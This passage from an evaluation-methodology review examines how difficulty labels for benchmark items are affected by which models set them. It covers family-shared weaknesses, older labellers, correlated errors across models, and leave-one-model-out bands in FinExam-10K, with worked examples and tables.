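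The flagged share was 7.2 to 7.5 percentage points higher for STEM items in all three comparisons. Flagged items can distort the measure of overall ability used to match the models, so Paquin and Jain repeated the test with ability measured on the 4,714 unflagged items, and the flagged share was still higher for STEM. The choice of labelling family therefore seems to matter most for mathematics and science questions, which research on easy-to-hard generalization relies on heavily.

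These percentages don't directly show how many items a difficulty split would misclassify. A flagged item may be harder or easier for the comparison family, and the published shares combine the two. Many flagged items will also be far from the cut-off between easy and hard, so a moderate shift would leave them in the same group. Some of the differences may also reflect a family's strengths in particular subjects. If a family is better at science than its overall score suggests, matching on the overall score will make many science items look easier for it. Matching on STEM ability for the STEM items would reduce this effect.

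The many fine-tuned copies within a family also make chance differences between base models look like well-established differences between families. Paquin and Jain acknowledge that this redundancy inflates anything counted over models. A useful baseline would split the Llama entries into two groups, with all copies of a base model in the same group, and run the test between the groups. If this also flagged 30 percent of items, the result for Yi would be weak evidence of differences between families.

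### Labels from one other family

These results matter when a single unrelated model family is used to label difficulty and avoid circularity, for instance when Mixtral models score the items and a Llama model is then tested. This keeps the tested model's own weaknesses from affecting the labels, unless the two families share them. However, some items will be labelled hard because of the labelling family's weaknesses, even though they are not especially hard for the tested model.

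If the labels average an unlimited number of models from one other family, the average score includes both the difficulty common to all models and that family's shared weakness. Under the invented variances, its variance is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and its standard deviation is 0.775. The evaluated model's mean z on the hard group is then (0.4 ÷ 0.775) × 1.159 = 0.599, compared with 0.733 for an unlimited number of families. All of the 0.599 comes from difficulty that the families share, so the residual dependence is zero, but the hard group is less hard than it could be. The evaluated model will score higher on it, and researchers may mistake the higher score for successful generalization from easy items.

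### When the evaluated model is far stronger than its labellers

Older labellers have another disadvantage because models improve quickly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* puts models from 2023 to early 2026 on a common ability scale for each subject area. On its science scale, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 is at −0.91 and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from early 2026, is at 1.76.

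Under the one-parameter formula, such a distance narrows the gap in success rates between easy and hard items without changing their order. If GPT-4 solves an easy item 80 percent of the time and a hard one 20 percent of the time, Kimi K2.6 would solve them 98 and 78 percent of the time, and the gap would shrink from 60 points to 20. A researcher who used GPT-4's results as difficulty labels might conclude that Kimi K2.6 carries its skills over from easy to hard problems unusually well, when the items labeled hard are simply much easier for Kimi K2.6 than for GPT-4.

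The formula assumes that the order of the items stays fixed. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) tested how well patterns learned from weak models hold for strong ones. The paper studies methods meant to save money by running a new model on a tenth of a benchmark's questions and predicting its full score from those. The methods learn from the answers of 30 source models. In the extrapolation test, the source models came from the weakest 50 or 70 percent on each benchmark and the tested models from the strongest 30 percent. The table gives the typical prediction error (root mean squared error) over seven leaderboard benchmarks, in points.

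| Method | Source models of all strengths | Weakest 70% | Weakest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on the most informative questions (mRMR++) | 1.93 | 8.58 | 11.36 |
| Item response theory combined with clustering (gp-IRT) | 2.35 | 4.10 | 4.28 |
| Average score on random questions | 3.54 | 3.84 | 3.82 |
| Random questions, adjusted using the source models' answers (AIPW) | 3.02 | 3.52 | 3.57 |

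The method that was best under normal conditions became about six times less accurate when it learned from the weaker half, and it put about 24 percent of pairs of tested models in the wrong order, up from 8 percent. It chooses questions of medium difficulty for the source models, and Bowyer and colleagues warn that a much stronger model may answer all of them correctly. A plain random sample, which doesn't use the source models, did better than every method except AIPW.

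Testing on a new model family increased error far less than testing on models of higher ability. When Bowyer and colleagues left one family out of the source models and tested on it, the best method's error rose only from 1.90 to 1.92 points on six benchmarks. This is compatible with the large number of items that the MMLU audit flagged. If some items are harder for a family and others are easier, the differences largely cancel in a total score, but they still affect a difficulty split, which depends on each item's position in the difficulty order.

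The choice of earlier models also affects the accuracy of ability estimates. In the most accurate method in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a language model reads two correct solutions to the same problem and judges which came from the more capable model. The method uses reference models of known ability to turn these judgements into an ability estimate for a new model. Removing the strongest reference models reduced accuracy substantially more than removing the weakest. In science, the squared error for models from early 2026 rose from 0.25 with references from the previous half-year to 10.39 with references from 2023.

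Greater strength may not be the only reason. When the researchers kept the reference models fixed, the error grew for both older and newer models the further they were in time from the references. The method also badly underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models in early 2025, by 2.1 to 3.0 units. A change in how models work can therefore make earlier models a poor guide even over a short period.

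Both studies are about predicting scores or abilities, so they are only indirect evidence about difficulty labels. A method can mispredict a strong model's total score and still put the items in roughly the right order of difficulty. The 0.832 correlation on MMLU is more direct evidence about that order, and it suggests that much of the order stays the same between model generations.

### Labels from past passes and failures

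Software developers already use earlier results in this way. In *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that fix reported faults in code. They grouped tasks by whether earlier versions of an agent had passed or failed them, then estimated a new version's success rate from a small part of each group. Their 58 runs were 45 repeats of one agent, 6 runs of that agent framework with different models or settings, and 7 runs across five different agents.

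Grouping tasks by past outcome and sampling from each group in proportion to its size reduced the median error by 31 to 51 percent compared with random selection, so past failures carry information about later runs. But at sample sizes of 5 and 10 percent, even the best of these simple methods had a worst-case error of up to 14 percent on a typical draw. Preserving the old balance of passes and failures suits Ayyad and colleagues' aim of finding out whether an update has changed an agent's overall performance. In a study of easy-to-hard generalization, the same labels would still reflect any weakness that the new version inherited from the old one. And if the new version could solve most of the tasks that its predecessors failed, the group labelled "hard" would no longer be hard for it.

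### Which earlier models to use

An earlier model's answers cannot reflect a newer model's chance errors or weaknesses that first appeared in the newer model's training. But a developer may build the newer model on the older one, reuse the older model's training data, or train the newer model on the older one's outputs. The two models will then share some weaknesses and fail some of the same items.

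*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* puts an item in the easy set if the three strongest models of the previous half-year all solve it, and in the hard set otherwise. This keeps the tested models' own answers out of the split, but the labelling models can still be predecessors of the tested ones. For the science items used with early-2026 models, the labelling models were Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax M2, and four of the eight tested models were newer Kimi or GLM models.

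The strongest recent models are the best labellers for telling hard items from very hard ones, but they are also more likely to share training data or methods with the model under test. Models from several years earlier are less likely to share these, but the items they find hard may now be routine. On MMLU, a reasonable compromise would be to use strong recent models but exclude every predecessor of the model under test.

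Researchers who have only old labels can at least check whether the hard group is still hard by running a few current models on it. These models should come from other families and have about the same overall ability as the evaluated model. If they also score close to 100 percent, the evaluated model's high score is weak evidence of generalization. If they score much lower, the items are still hard for models of that strength, and the evaluated model's result deserves more attention. Researchers should leave the evaluated model out of this check, because including it could make the split circular again.

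## Panels drawn from several model families, and the errors that families share

Using labels from several outside families reduces the effect of any one family's weaknesses, as long as those weaknesses differ between families. Kordi and colleagues, and Paquin and Jain, used leaderboard pools containing whatever models people had submitted. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) chose their panel deliberately in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*.

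### A panel of nine models

Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, a method from Wang and colleagues, searches for test items that a model passes about half the time, because these reveal most about its ability. Comparing models this way requires a common difficulty scale. They built a scale for each of four behaviours from the answers of nine reference models. The behaviours are refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that sound harmful, following instructions with constraints, and sticking to a correct answer when the user argues against it.

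The panel of nine had three Qwen models, three Gemma models, two Mistral models and one DeepSeek distillation, which is a smaller model trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The models ranged from 4 to 72 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues considered two more R1 distillations but left them out so that one training recipe would not have too much influence.

Three distillations in a panel of eleven would have been a smaller share than Qwen already had in the panel of nine, so their number alone does not justify this exclusion. A better reason is that one of the excluded distillations was built on Qwen and would have been a fourth relative of any Qwen model under test. The distillation that stayed was built on Llama, so a Llama model under test also has a relative on this panel, although Llama is not one of its four named families.

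For each behaviour, Wang and colleagues made 500 items by combining simple requests with random additions that tend to make them harder, such as a length limit or a persuasive rebuttal. Each model had up to 40 attempts at each item. With 40 attempts, the standard error of a 50 percent pass rate is √(0.25 ÷ 40), or 7.9 percentage points, and averaging over nine models reduces it to 2.6, so noise from single runs has little effect on the labels. To reduce computation, they made 14 attempts first and dropped any item on which every model had either passed all 14 or failed all 14. This cut the number of answers by an estimated 15 percent on average.

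They then kept the items that at least one model passed between 20 and 80 percent of the time, and fitted the one-parameter IRT model to these. The filter suits their aim of measuring ability precisely, but it would be a poor choice for a study of easy-to-hard generalization because it removes the hardest items, those that all nine models nearly always fail. It also removes items that some models nearly always pass and the rest nearly always fail, such as those that every Qwen model passes and every Gemma model fails. These items are the clearest evidence of family weakness, so removing them can make the families look more alike than they are.

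### What the stability check can detect

To test the scale, Wang and colleagues removed one model at a time, re-estimated the difficulties from the other eight, and compared the results with the originals. The table shows the lowest rank correlation over the nine removals and the typical change in an item's difficulty. The last column gives the change expected if the IRT model were exactly right, which they estimated from 100 simulated sets of answers.

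| Behaviour | Items kept | Lowest rank correlation | Median change | 95th percentile of change | Median change in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 293 | 0.992 | 0.115 | 0.438 | 0.035 |
| Answering harmless requests | 299 | 0.978 | 0.080 | 0.343 | 0.032 |
| Following constraints | 183 | 0.988 | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.034 |
| Resisting user pressure | 416 | 0.988 | 0.091 | 0.500 | 0.029 |

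If a model passes an item half the time, a change of 0.123 in the item's difficulty would move the predicted pass rate to 47 or 53 percent, and a change of 0.519 would move it to 37 or 63 percent. The difficulty of a few items changed by more than 10 units, probably because the removed model was the only one with a mixed record on them. The median changes were 2.5 to 3.6 times as large as in the simulations, which suggests that some items are harder for particular models than the IRT formula allows. Wang and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

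This check can give high rank correlations even when family weaknesses affect the labels, because removing one Qwen model leaves two others on the panel. Suppose the evaluated model is a Qwen model from outside the panel, and the variances are the invented ones from the earlier worked example. Qwen makes up a third of the panel, so by the formula s ÷ (2 + s), one seventh of the hard group's measured hardness comes from weaknesses of the Qwen family. The average label scores before and after removing one Qwen model would still correlate at 0.995, and removing all three would still give a correlation of 0.958.

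Removing the evaluated model's whole family, however, loses little of the difficulty that all models share. In the same example, the Qwen model's mean z on the hard group is 0.781 with the full panel, of which 0.669 comes from shared difficulty and 0.112 from the Qwen family. With only the six models from other families, the mean is 0.648, all of it from shared difficulty, which is just 0.021 less than the shared part under the full panel.

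Wang and colleagues also argue that the panel is varied because a different family has the top-scoring model in each of the four behaviours. That argument counts Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, although the panel's balance depends on counting them as one. A high average score also doesn't show which items are hard for a family's models. Two families could differ greatly in overall ability and still have the same order of item difficulty.

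### How often models give the same wrong answer

The calculation above assumes that different families have unrelated weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests how similar models' mistakes are, using three datasets. The first has 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, most with ten options. The second has 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions from HELM, a set of language-model tests run at Stanford University. The third has 20 models' ratings of how well 60 résumés fit 30 job descriptions.

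For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues calculated how often the two chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The average was 42.3 percent on the leaderboard questions, compared with 12.7 percent if each model had picked among the wrong options at random. On HELM it was 60 percent, compared with 33.3 percent by chance. Every leaderboard pair and 97.5 percent of HELM pairs exceeded the random rate.

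Models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options draw more models than others. Suppose one wrong option draws 75 percent of mistaken models, another 15 percent and the last 10 percent. Two mistaken models that choose independently will agree with probability 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.595, close to the HELM average. The observed agreement could therefore arise even if the models shared nothing but a tendency to choose the same wrong options.

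Kim and colleagues then used regression to relate each pair's agreement to the characteristics of its two models. The next table gives the main results in percentage points. The last row adds the separate effects of each model's accuracy to the extra effect when both are accurate.

| | Open LLM Leaderboard | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated pair of average accuracy | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
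| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 | +13.6 |

Models make more similar mistakes when they share a developer or a base architecture, and also when they are more accurate. On HELM, two accurate models from different developers are predicted to give the same wrong answer on 73.8 percent of the questions they both get wrong, compared with 62.4 percent for two average models from the same developer. The published standard errors appear to treat every pair of models as an independent observation, although each HELM model appears in 70 pairs, so the small effect of sharing a developer on HELM is less certain than those errors suggest.

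The résumé results are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the résumé and job pairs themselves and measured how strongly different models' deviations from those ratings were correlated. The correlation was 0.65 for pairs of unrelated models with average accuracy, and a shared developer made no statistically significant difference. But any error in a human rating shifts every model's deviation in the same direction, which raises the correlation even if the models share no errors.

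Outsiders also can't always tell which models are related. Text-unicorn, from Google, and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87 percent of the HELM questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related. Counting them as separate families would give a panel almost no protection against their shared weaknesses, so researchers should check how closely panel members' answers match as well as where the models come from.

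### Failing the same items

Difficulty labels depend on which questions a model fails, not on which wrong option it chooses. Suppose two models each fail 30 of 100 questions. If they fail the same 30 but never choose the same wrong option, their agreement on shared mistakes is zero, yet one model's failures predict the other's perfectly. If they share only 9 failures, the number expected by chance, but choose the same wrong option on all 9, their agreement is 100 percent, yet one model's failures don't help predict the other's.

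Kim and colleagues' main measure covers only the choice of wrong option, but their appendix gives enough to estimate shared failure. It reports three agreement rates: A over all questions, E over questions that at least one model missed, and B over questions that both missed. Two models that are both right always agree, so

share of questions that at least one model missed = (1 − A) ÷ (1 − E),

share that both missed = E × (share that at least one missed) ÷ B.

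For a pair of unrelated HELM models with average accuracy, A is 0.690, E is 0.240 and B is 0.602. About 41 percent of the questions are therefore missed by at least one model, and about 16 percent by both. These shares add up to the sum of the two models' error rates, so the average error rate is about 29 percent. If the models failed independently, both would miss only 8 percent of the questions. The table applies the same method to more accurate pairs and to the leaderboard. The figures are approximate because they come from fitted regression lines, not from counts of shared failures.

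| Unrelated pair | Both fail | Both fail if independent | Correlation between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard, average accuracy | 41% | 29% | 0.45 |
| Leaderboard, both one standard deviation more accurate | 35% | 23% | 0.49 |
| HELM, average accuracy | 16% | 8% | 0.40 |
| HELM, both one standard deviation more accurate | 9% | 2% | 0.54 |

Models from different developers therefore fail many of the same items. A multi-family panel depends on this overlap, because if the failures were unrelated, labels from other families could not predict which items are hard for the evaluated model. The correlations are well below 1, however, so any one model is only a rough guide to another.

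Related models fail more of the same questions. The published coefficients are not exactly consistent with each other, but they suggest that two leaderboard models with the same developer and base architecture both fail between 42 and 49 percent of the questions, compared with 41 percent for unrelated pairs.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared four newer models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three of Anthropic's Claude models, on 46 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. He took each model's most common answer over repeated attempts. Ding calls the comparison exploratory, partly because the Claude models answered each question only ten times and he could not control their sampling settings.

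| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both missed | Same wrong option | Share | Expected share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% | 0.07 |

The expected share accounts for models' preferences for certain answer letters, so it is a fairer baseline than uniform guessing. For example, models in Ding's study tended to avoid option D even after he shuffled the options.

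The number of questions both models missed is more relevant to difficulty labels. GPT-4.1 answered about 48 percent of Ding's GPQA questions correctly, Sonnet 63 percent and Opus 58 percent. If these rates hold for the 46 shared questions and the models fail independently, GPT-4.1 should share about 9 misses with Sonnet and 10 with Opus. It actually shared 14 and 12. The Sonnet result suggests substantial shared failure, while the excess for Opus is small enough to be chance.

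### Real difficulty or a common blind spot

All four models missed the same six of Ding's 46 questions. These questions might be very demanding, or the models might share a misconception that a competent chemist or physicist would not have. The answer key could also be wrong. On one of the six, the keyed answer is B and every model chose D.

The models' answers alone cannot show which explanation is right. The shared difficulty g is the sum of d, the demands an item places on any competent solver, and c, the difficulty added by a weakness that all language models share. If c were one unit higher and d one unit lower, g would not change, and every model would have the same chance of failing, however many models, families and attempts the panel included.

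Knowing which wrong option the models chose doesn't establish whether the question is difficult or the models share an error. If they scatter over several options, they may be guessing at a hard question. If they converge on one, they may share a false belief learned from similar training text, but a difficult question can also have one especially tempting wrong option. Models also converge when the answer key is wrong, because those that know the right answer all choose it.

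The high overlap among accurate models has the same two possible explanations. Strong models may have overcome their individual weaknesses, so that they fail mostly on demanding items. They may also have become more alike because developers train them on similar data or on each other's outputs. Faulty answer keys would also contribute. About 6 percent of questions were faulty in the MMLU sample that Paquin and Jain matched to a re-annotation. If half of those had a wrong key and both models gave the true answer, they would account for about 3 of the 9 percentage points of shared failure between accurate HELM models.

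A shared weakness can even make a panel look better. In the invented example, labels from ten other families with unrelated weaknesses gave the evaluated model a mean z of 0.684 on the hard group. If half of the variance in family weakness is instead common to every family, the mean rises to 0.781 because the labels predict the model's failures more accurately. The common weakness accounts for one fifth of that hardness, and adding more families would not change this fraction.

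Evidence from outside the panel can help define difficulty. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on questions about Colombian law, without internet access. They sorted 682 short-answer questions into three levels of complexity by the legal task involved. Low-complexity questions asked for facts that are easy to look up, such as whether a norm exists or which authority is competent, while high-complexity questions required legal reasoning, such as resolving a conflict between norms. The models were more reliable on medium-complexity questions than on low- or high-complexity ones.

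A panel of these models would therefore rate many of the simplest legal questions as harder than questions that require more understanding. One likely reason is that the models were trained on too little Colombian legal text to recall particular norms, a weakness they would share. The scoring may also contribute, because a longer answer can earn partial credit more easily than an answer about one specific norm.

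Experts can check the most suspicious items. Manrique and colleagues' benchmark also has 305 multiple-choice questions, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5 percent of them correctly, so at most 29 can have been missed by all 15 models. Specialists reviewed every question, but most areas of law had only one specialist, and Manrique and colleagues did not measure agreement between independent reviewers. A second lawyer could check 29 questions for wrong answer keys and judge how hard they are for someone with legal training.

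How much a weakness shared across model families matters depends on the claim being tested. If a study tests whether training on items that are easy for language models helps with items that are hard for them, shared weaknesses are part of what it is studying. If it tests whether people could supervise a model on problems they cannot solve themselves, items that only language models get wrong are a poor substitute for problems that people cannot solve.

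### The objection that difficulty depends on the model

Difficulty labels from other models can also be wrong for the model under test. Yoon, Jeong and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* to methods that use one language model to estimate difficulty for another. The failure correlations of 0.40 to 0.54 between unrelated models give the objection some support, although noise in single answers also lowers those correlations.

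Yoon and colleagues wanted to reduce the computation needed for self-consistency, a technique in which a model answers a question many times and the most common answer is used. Their method reads the evaluated model's internal activations once, before it answers, and uses a small classifier to estimate how hard the question is. The model gives a single answer to questions estimated to be easy. For the others, it keeps answering until enough of its answers agree. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, this reduced the average number of answers from Gemma3-4B from 40 to 5.17, with accuracy of 70.0 percent, compared with 67.6 percent for the full 40. Part of the reduction comes from the stopping rule, so the result doesn't show how much the model's own difficulty estimates contributed.

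Their estimates are also less specific to the model than the objection suggests. Yoon and colleagues used the model's own activations, but they trained the classifier to distinguish the lowest and highest of the five difficulty levels that come with the MATH dataset. These levels are the same for every model and do not depend on which problems the model fails.

Difficulty specific to the model is the right target for allocating computation. If a model struggles with a question because of unusual notation, it needs extra attempts, even if the question is easy for every other model. The reason for the difficulty doesn't matter here, because no later conclusion depends on it.

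In a test of generalization, it matters why questions are hard. Suppose 100 questions are hard for all models and another 100 are hard only for the evaluated model, because of their notation. After training on easy questions, the model solves 60 of the first 100 and 10 of the second 100. A hard group based on the model's own failures contains all 200 questions, and the model scores 35 percent on it. A hard group based on unrelated models contains only the first 100, and the model scores 60 percent. A developer deciding which questions to give extra attempts needs to know about all 200. But a researcher who reported the 35 percent as evidence of weak transfer to hard problems would mostly be describing the model's trouble with notation.

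The objection is still right that using other models has a drawback. Some items in the panel's hard group will be easy for the evaluated model, perhaps because its developer trained it on similar problems, and these will raise its score whether or not training on easy items helped. Researchers can deal with this by testing the model on the same items before training and reporting the gain, as Kordi and colleagues did.

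## Leaving the tested model out of its own labels: FinExam-10K

Labelling difficulty with outside models requires some models that are not being tested. Researchers who publish a leaderboard usually want to rank every model they have run, which leaves none to use only for labelling. Leave-one-model-out labelling avoids this problem. When each model is evaluated, its difficulty labels come from the results of all the others.

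*FINEXAM-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied this to 10,198 multiple-choice questions based on two finance qualifications, the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) and the Financial Risk Manager (FRM). Seventeen models answered every question once. The researchers used ten of them through their providers' application programming interfaces (APIs) and ran the other seven on their own machines.

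### How the bands work

If A of the ten API models and L of the seven local models answer an item correctly, its score is

s = ½ × (A ÷ 10 + L ÷ 7).

The item is easy if s is at least 2/3, hard if s is at most 1/3, and medium otherwise. These global bands contain 6,578 easy, 2,183 medium and 1,437 hard items.

When Lin and colleagues report results for one model, they drop its answers and recalculate every item's score from the other 16 models. The formula becomes ½ × (A ÷ 9 + L ÷ 7) if the dropped model is an API model, and ½ × (A ÷ 10 + L ÷ 6) if it is a local model. The cut-offs stay the same, so only items close to a cut-off can change band.

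Suppose seven API models, including Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, solve an item and no local model does. The item's global score is 0.35, which makes it medium. Without Gemini, six of nine API models solve it, so the score falls to 0.333 and the item becomes hard. Now suppose five API models and one local model solve an item that Gemini fails. Leaving Gemini out raises the item's score from 0.321 to 0.349, which moves it from hard to medium. At this cut-off, leaving Gemini out can only add items it solved to the hard band and remove items it failed, because dropping a correct answer can never raise an item's score and dropping a wrong one can never lower it.

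### Results by band

The table gives the accuracy of 11 of the 17 models, each on the bands set by the other 16.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 97.92% | 82.13% | 34.68% | 85.29% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 98.09% | 81.97% | 30.14% | 84.75% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 97.23% | 76.23% | 26.36% | 82.55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.32% | 75.05% | 26.63% | 82.40% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 96.73% | 69.72% | 19.82% | 80.09% |
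| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 95.05% | 71.54% | 23.02% | 79.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.87% | 68.60% | 18.28% | 79.75% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 91.91% | 57.86% | 20.15% | 74.74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.85% | 53.98% | 23.54% | 73.85% |
| DianJin-R1-32B | 83.51% | 39.81% | 12.63% | 64.93% |
| Fin-R1-7B | 66.38% | 25.48% | 14.15% | 51.53% |

In their abstract, Lin and colleagues report that Gemini scored 34.68 percent on the global hard band, but their results table lists that score under the leave-one-model-out band. The table must be right, because the global hard band has 1,437 questions and no whole number of correct answers out of 1,437 gives 34.68 percent.

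Random guessing would score about 32 percent on the hard items, since CFA questions have three options and FRM questions have four. Every model except Gemini scored below that. The cut-off partly explains this. A three-option question would have only about a 50 percent chance of landing in the hard band if all 17 models guessed at random, and a much higher chance if most of them chose the same wrong option. But a model that guessed independently of the others would get about a third of its leave-one-model-out hard items right. DianJin got 12.63 percent, so it must tend to make the same mistakes as the models that set its labels. Its own failures cannot explain the score, because they were not used to select those items.

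Many of the hard items are also missing information. Examiners often attach several questions to one case description or table, and 1,065 of the 1,437 items in the global hard band lost such material when the questions were separated. That makes them hard for any solver, so leaving the tested model out of the labels doesn't remove them. On the 372 complete items, Gemini scored 54.57 percent, and only three models beat the 30.40 percent expected from guessing. But Lin and colleagues used the global labels for this result, and those include each tested model's own answers. The rise from 34.68 to 54.57 percent therefore comes partly from changing the labelling method and partly from removing incomplete questions.

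### How much weight one model has

Lin and colleagues gave the two groups equal weight in the average so that the ten API models would not outweigh the seven local ones. They also tried a plain average of all 17 models, and an average that gave equal weight to three groups: the ten API models, two general-purpose local models from OpenAI (GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B), and five local models specialized in finance. The last four columns of the next table are calculated from the group sizes.

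| Weighting | Easy | Medium | Hard | One API model | One GPT-OSS model | One finance model | All seven OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6,826 | 2,025 | 1,347 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 41.2% |
| Two equal groups (used for the bands) | 6,578 | 2,183 | 1,437 | 5.0% | 7.1% | 7.1% | 39.3% |
| Three equal groups | 6,757 | 1,714 | 1,727 | 3.3% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 50.0% |

Under the plain average, leaving a model out removes 1/17 of the evidence about each item. With two equal groups, it removes 1/20 for an API model and 1/14 for a local one. With three groups, it removes 1/6 for each GPT-OSS model, because that model shares its group with only one other. The largest hard band has 380 more items than the smallest. The two-group and three-group rules put 9.2 percent of all items, about 940, in different bands.

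Some methods give a single model far more weight than any of these rules do. *RankLLM* (2026) uses Empirical Interaction Propagation, in which difficulty and competence scores update each other. On one question, GPT-4o, one of 30 models on the panel, accounted for 32.69 percent of the difficulty score.

### Siblings that stay on the panel

Leaving out the evaluated model removes its individual weaknesses and chance errors from the labels, but weaknesses it shares with other models from the same family can still affect them. The invented variances from the opening example (0.4 for shared difficulty g and 0.2 each for family weakness f, individual weakness u and noise e) illustrate the size of this effect. Suppose the remaining panel has ten models, four from the evaluated model's family and one from each of six other families.

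- The siblings make up 4/10 of the panel, so they contribute (4/10)² × 0.2 = 0.032 to the variance of the average label through family weakness. The six unrelated models contribute 6 × (1/10)² × 0.2 = 0.012.
- Individual weakness and noise contribute 0.2 ÷ 10 = 0.02 each. With 0.4 from shared difficulty, the total is 0.484, and the standard deviation is 0.696.
- The evaluated model's family weakness has a covariance of 4/10 × 0.2 = 0.08 with the label.
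- The family's part of the hard group's mean z is therefore (0.08 ÷ 0.696) × 1.159 = 0.133.

The next table compares this panel with three alternatives. Small mismatches come from rounding.

| Labels set by | from g | from f | from u | from e | Mean z on the hard group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluated model alone, same run | 0.464 | 0.232 | 0.232 | 0.232 | 1.159 |
| The model, four siblings and six unrelated models | 0.664 | 0.151 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.875 |
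| Four siblings and six unrelated models | 0.666 | 0.133 | 0 | 0 | 0.800 |
| Six unrelated models | 0.656 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.656 |

Leaving out only the tested model removes little, because a panel of this size already dilutes that model's own weaknesses and noise. The family part falls from 0.151 to 0.133, which is still a sixth of the hard group's measured hardness. Leaving out the model's whole family reduces the family part to zero, while the shared difficulty falls only from 0.666 to 0.656.

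FinExam-10K's panel has a larger family than this example, with seven of its 17 models from OpenAI. When Lin and colleagues leave out GPT-5.6-Sol, the other six still hold 4/18 + 2/14 = 36.5 percent of the weight. If all seven count as one family, then by the earlier formula s ÷ (2 + s), about 15 percent of the hard band's hardness for GPT-5.6-Sol would come from family weakness. Gemini is the only Google model on the panel, so its labels contain no such component.

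Suppose, for example, that all seven OpenAI models fail a question, while three of the five other API models and two of the five finance models solve it. GPT-5.6-Sol's leave-one-model-out score for the item is ½ × (3/9 + 2/7) = 0.310, so the item is labeled hard. With every OpenAI model left out, the score is ½ × (3/5 + 2/5) = 0.5, so the item is labeled medium. The item counts as hard for GPT-5.6-Sol only because the other OpenAI models also failed it.

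However, the published scores show no consistent penalty for OpenAI models. GPT-5.6-Terra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have almost the same accuracy, both overall and on hard items. On hard items, GPT-5.6-Luna scores 3.2 points lower than Claude-Sonnet-5 but 1.5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-5.5 scores 3.4 points higher than Qwen3.7-Max. The comparison is rough because GPT-5.5 ran with reasoning switched off and the two DeepSeek models are related to each other. These differences could easily hide a modest family effect.

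*RankLLM* offers some evidence that family blind spots are rare. In its pool of 30 models, there were only 246 questions out of 35,550 (0.69 percent) where at least two models from one family failed and that family supplied more than 90 percent of the difficulty score. But that threshold catches only questions that hardly any models outside the family fail. In the OpenAI example above, the siblings account for just over half of the weighted failures, so this check would miss the question even though it is mislabelled.

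To leave out a whole family, researchers need to know which models belong to it. The repository name of one finance model, Llama-3.1-Hawkish-8B, shows its base model, but the names Fin-R1-7B and DianJin-R1-32B don't. In studies of easy-to-hard generalization, the evaluated model is usually a newly trained copy of an existing one. Leaving out only the copy would change nothing, because it was never on the panel, so researchers have to leave out the original model and its other descendants.

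### Every model gets a different hard set

The main drawback of leave-one-model-out labels is that models are no longer scored on the same set of hard items. Take a question that no local model solves and seven API models do, including Gemini but not GPT-5.6-Sol. Without Gemini's answer, the question's score is 6/18 = 0.333, so it counts as a hard item that Gemini solved. Without GPT-5.6-Sol's answer, the score is 7/18 = 0.389, so the question isn't in GPT-5.6-Sol's hard band and the failure doesn't lower that model's hard score. Gemini's lead of 4.5 points on hard items partly depends on borderline items like this one.

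Leaving out the tested model also changes the size of the bands. If Fin-R1-7B's bands were as large as the global ones, its three scores would combine to an overall accuracy of 50.27 percent, but its real accuracy is 51.53 percent. The difference is about 130 correct answers, and roughly 300 items would have to move from medium to easy to explain it. A shift in this direction is expected because Fin-R1-7B is the weakest model on the panel, so most items look easier without it. For Gemini the difference goes the other way, with a combined accuracy of 85.63 percent and a real accuracy of 85.29 percent. The models that define the hard band are therefore somewhat weaker when the tested model is strong than when it is weak, which slightly exaggerates the gap between strong and weak models.

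Taking the same number of top-scoring items for each model would make the sets equal in size, but the items would still differ. Researchers could instead report every model's accuracy on the items that are hard in all 17 versions. Every model would then be scored on the same items, but some of the circularity would return, because the evaluated model's own answer can decide whether an item counts. Suppose one local model and four API models solve a question, and the evaluated model is another API model. If it fails, the question is hard in every version and stays in the common set. If it succeeds, the question becomes medium in the versions that leave out an API model that failed, so the question drops out of the common set.

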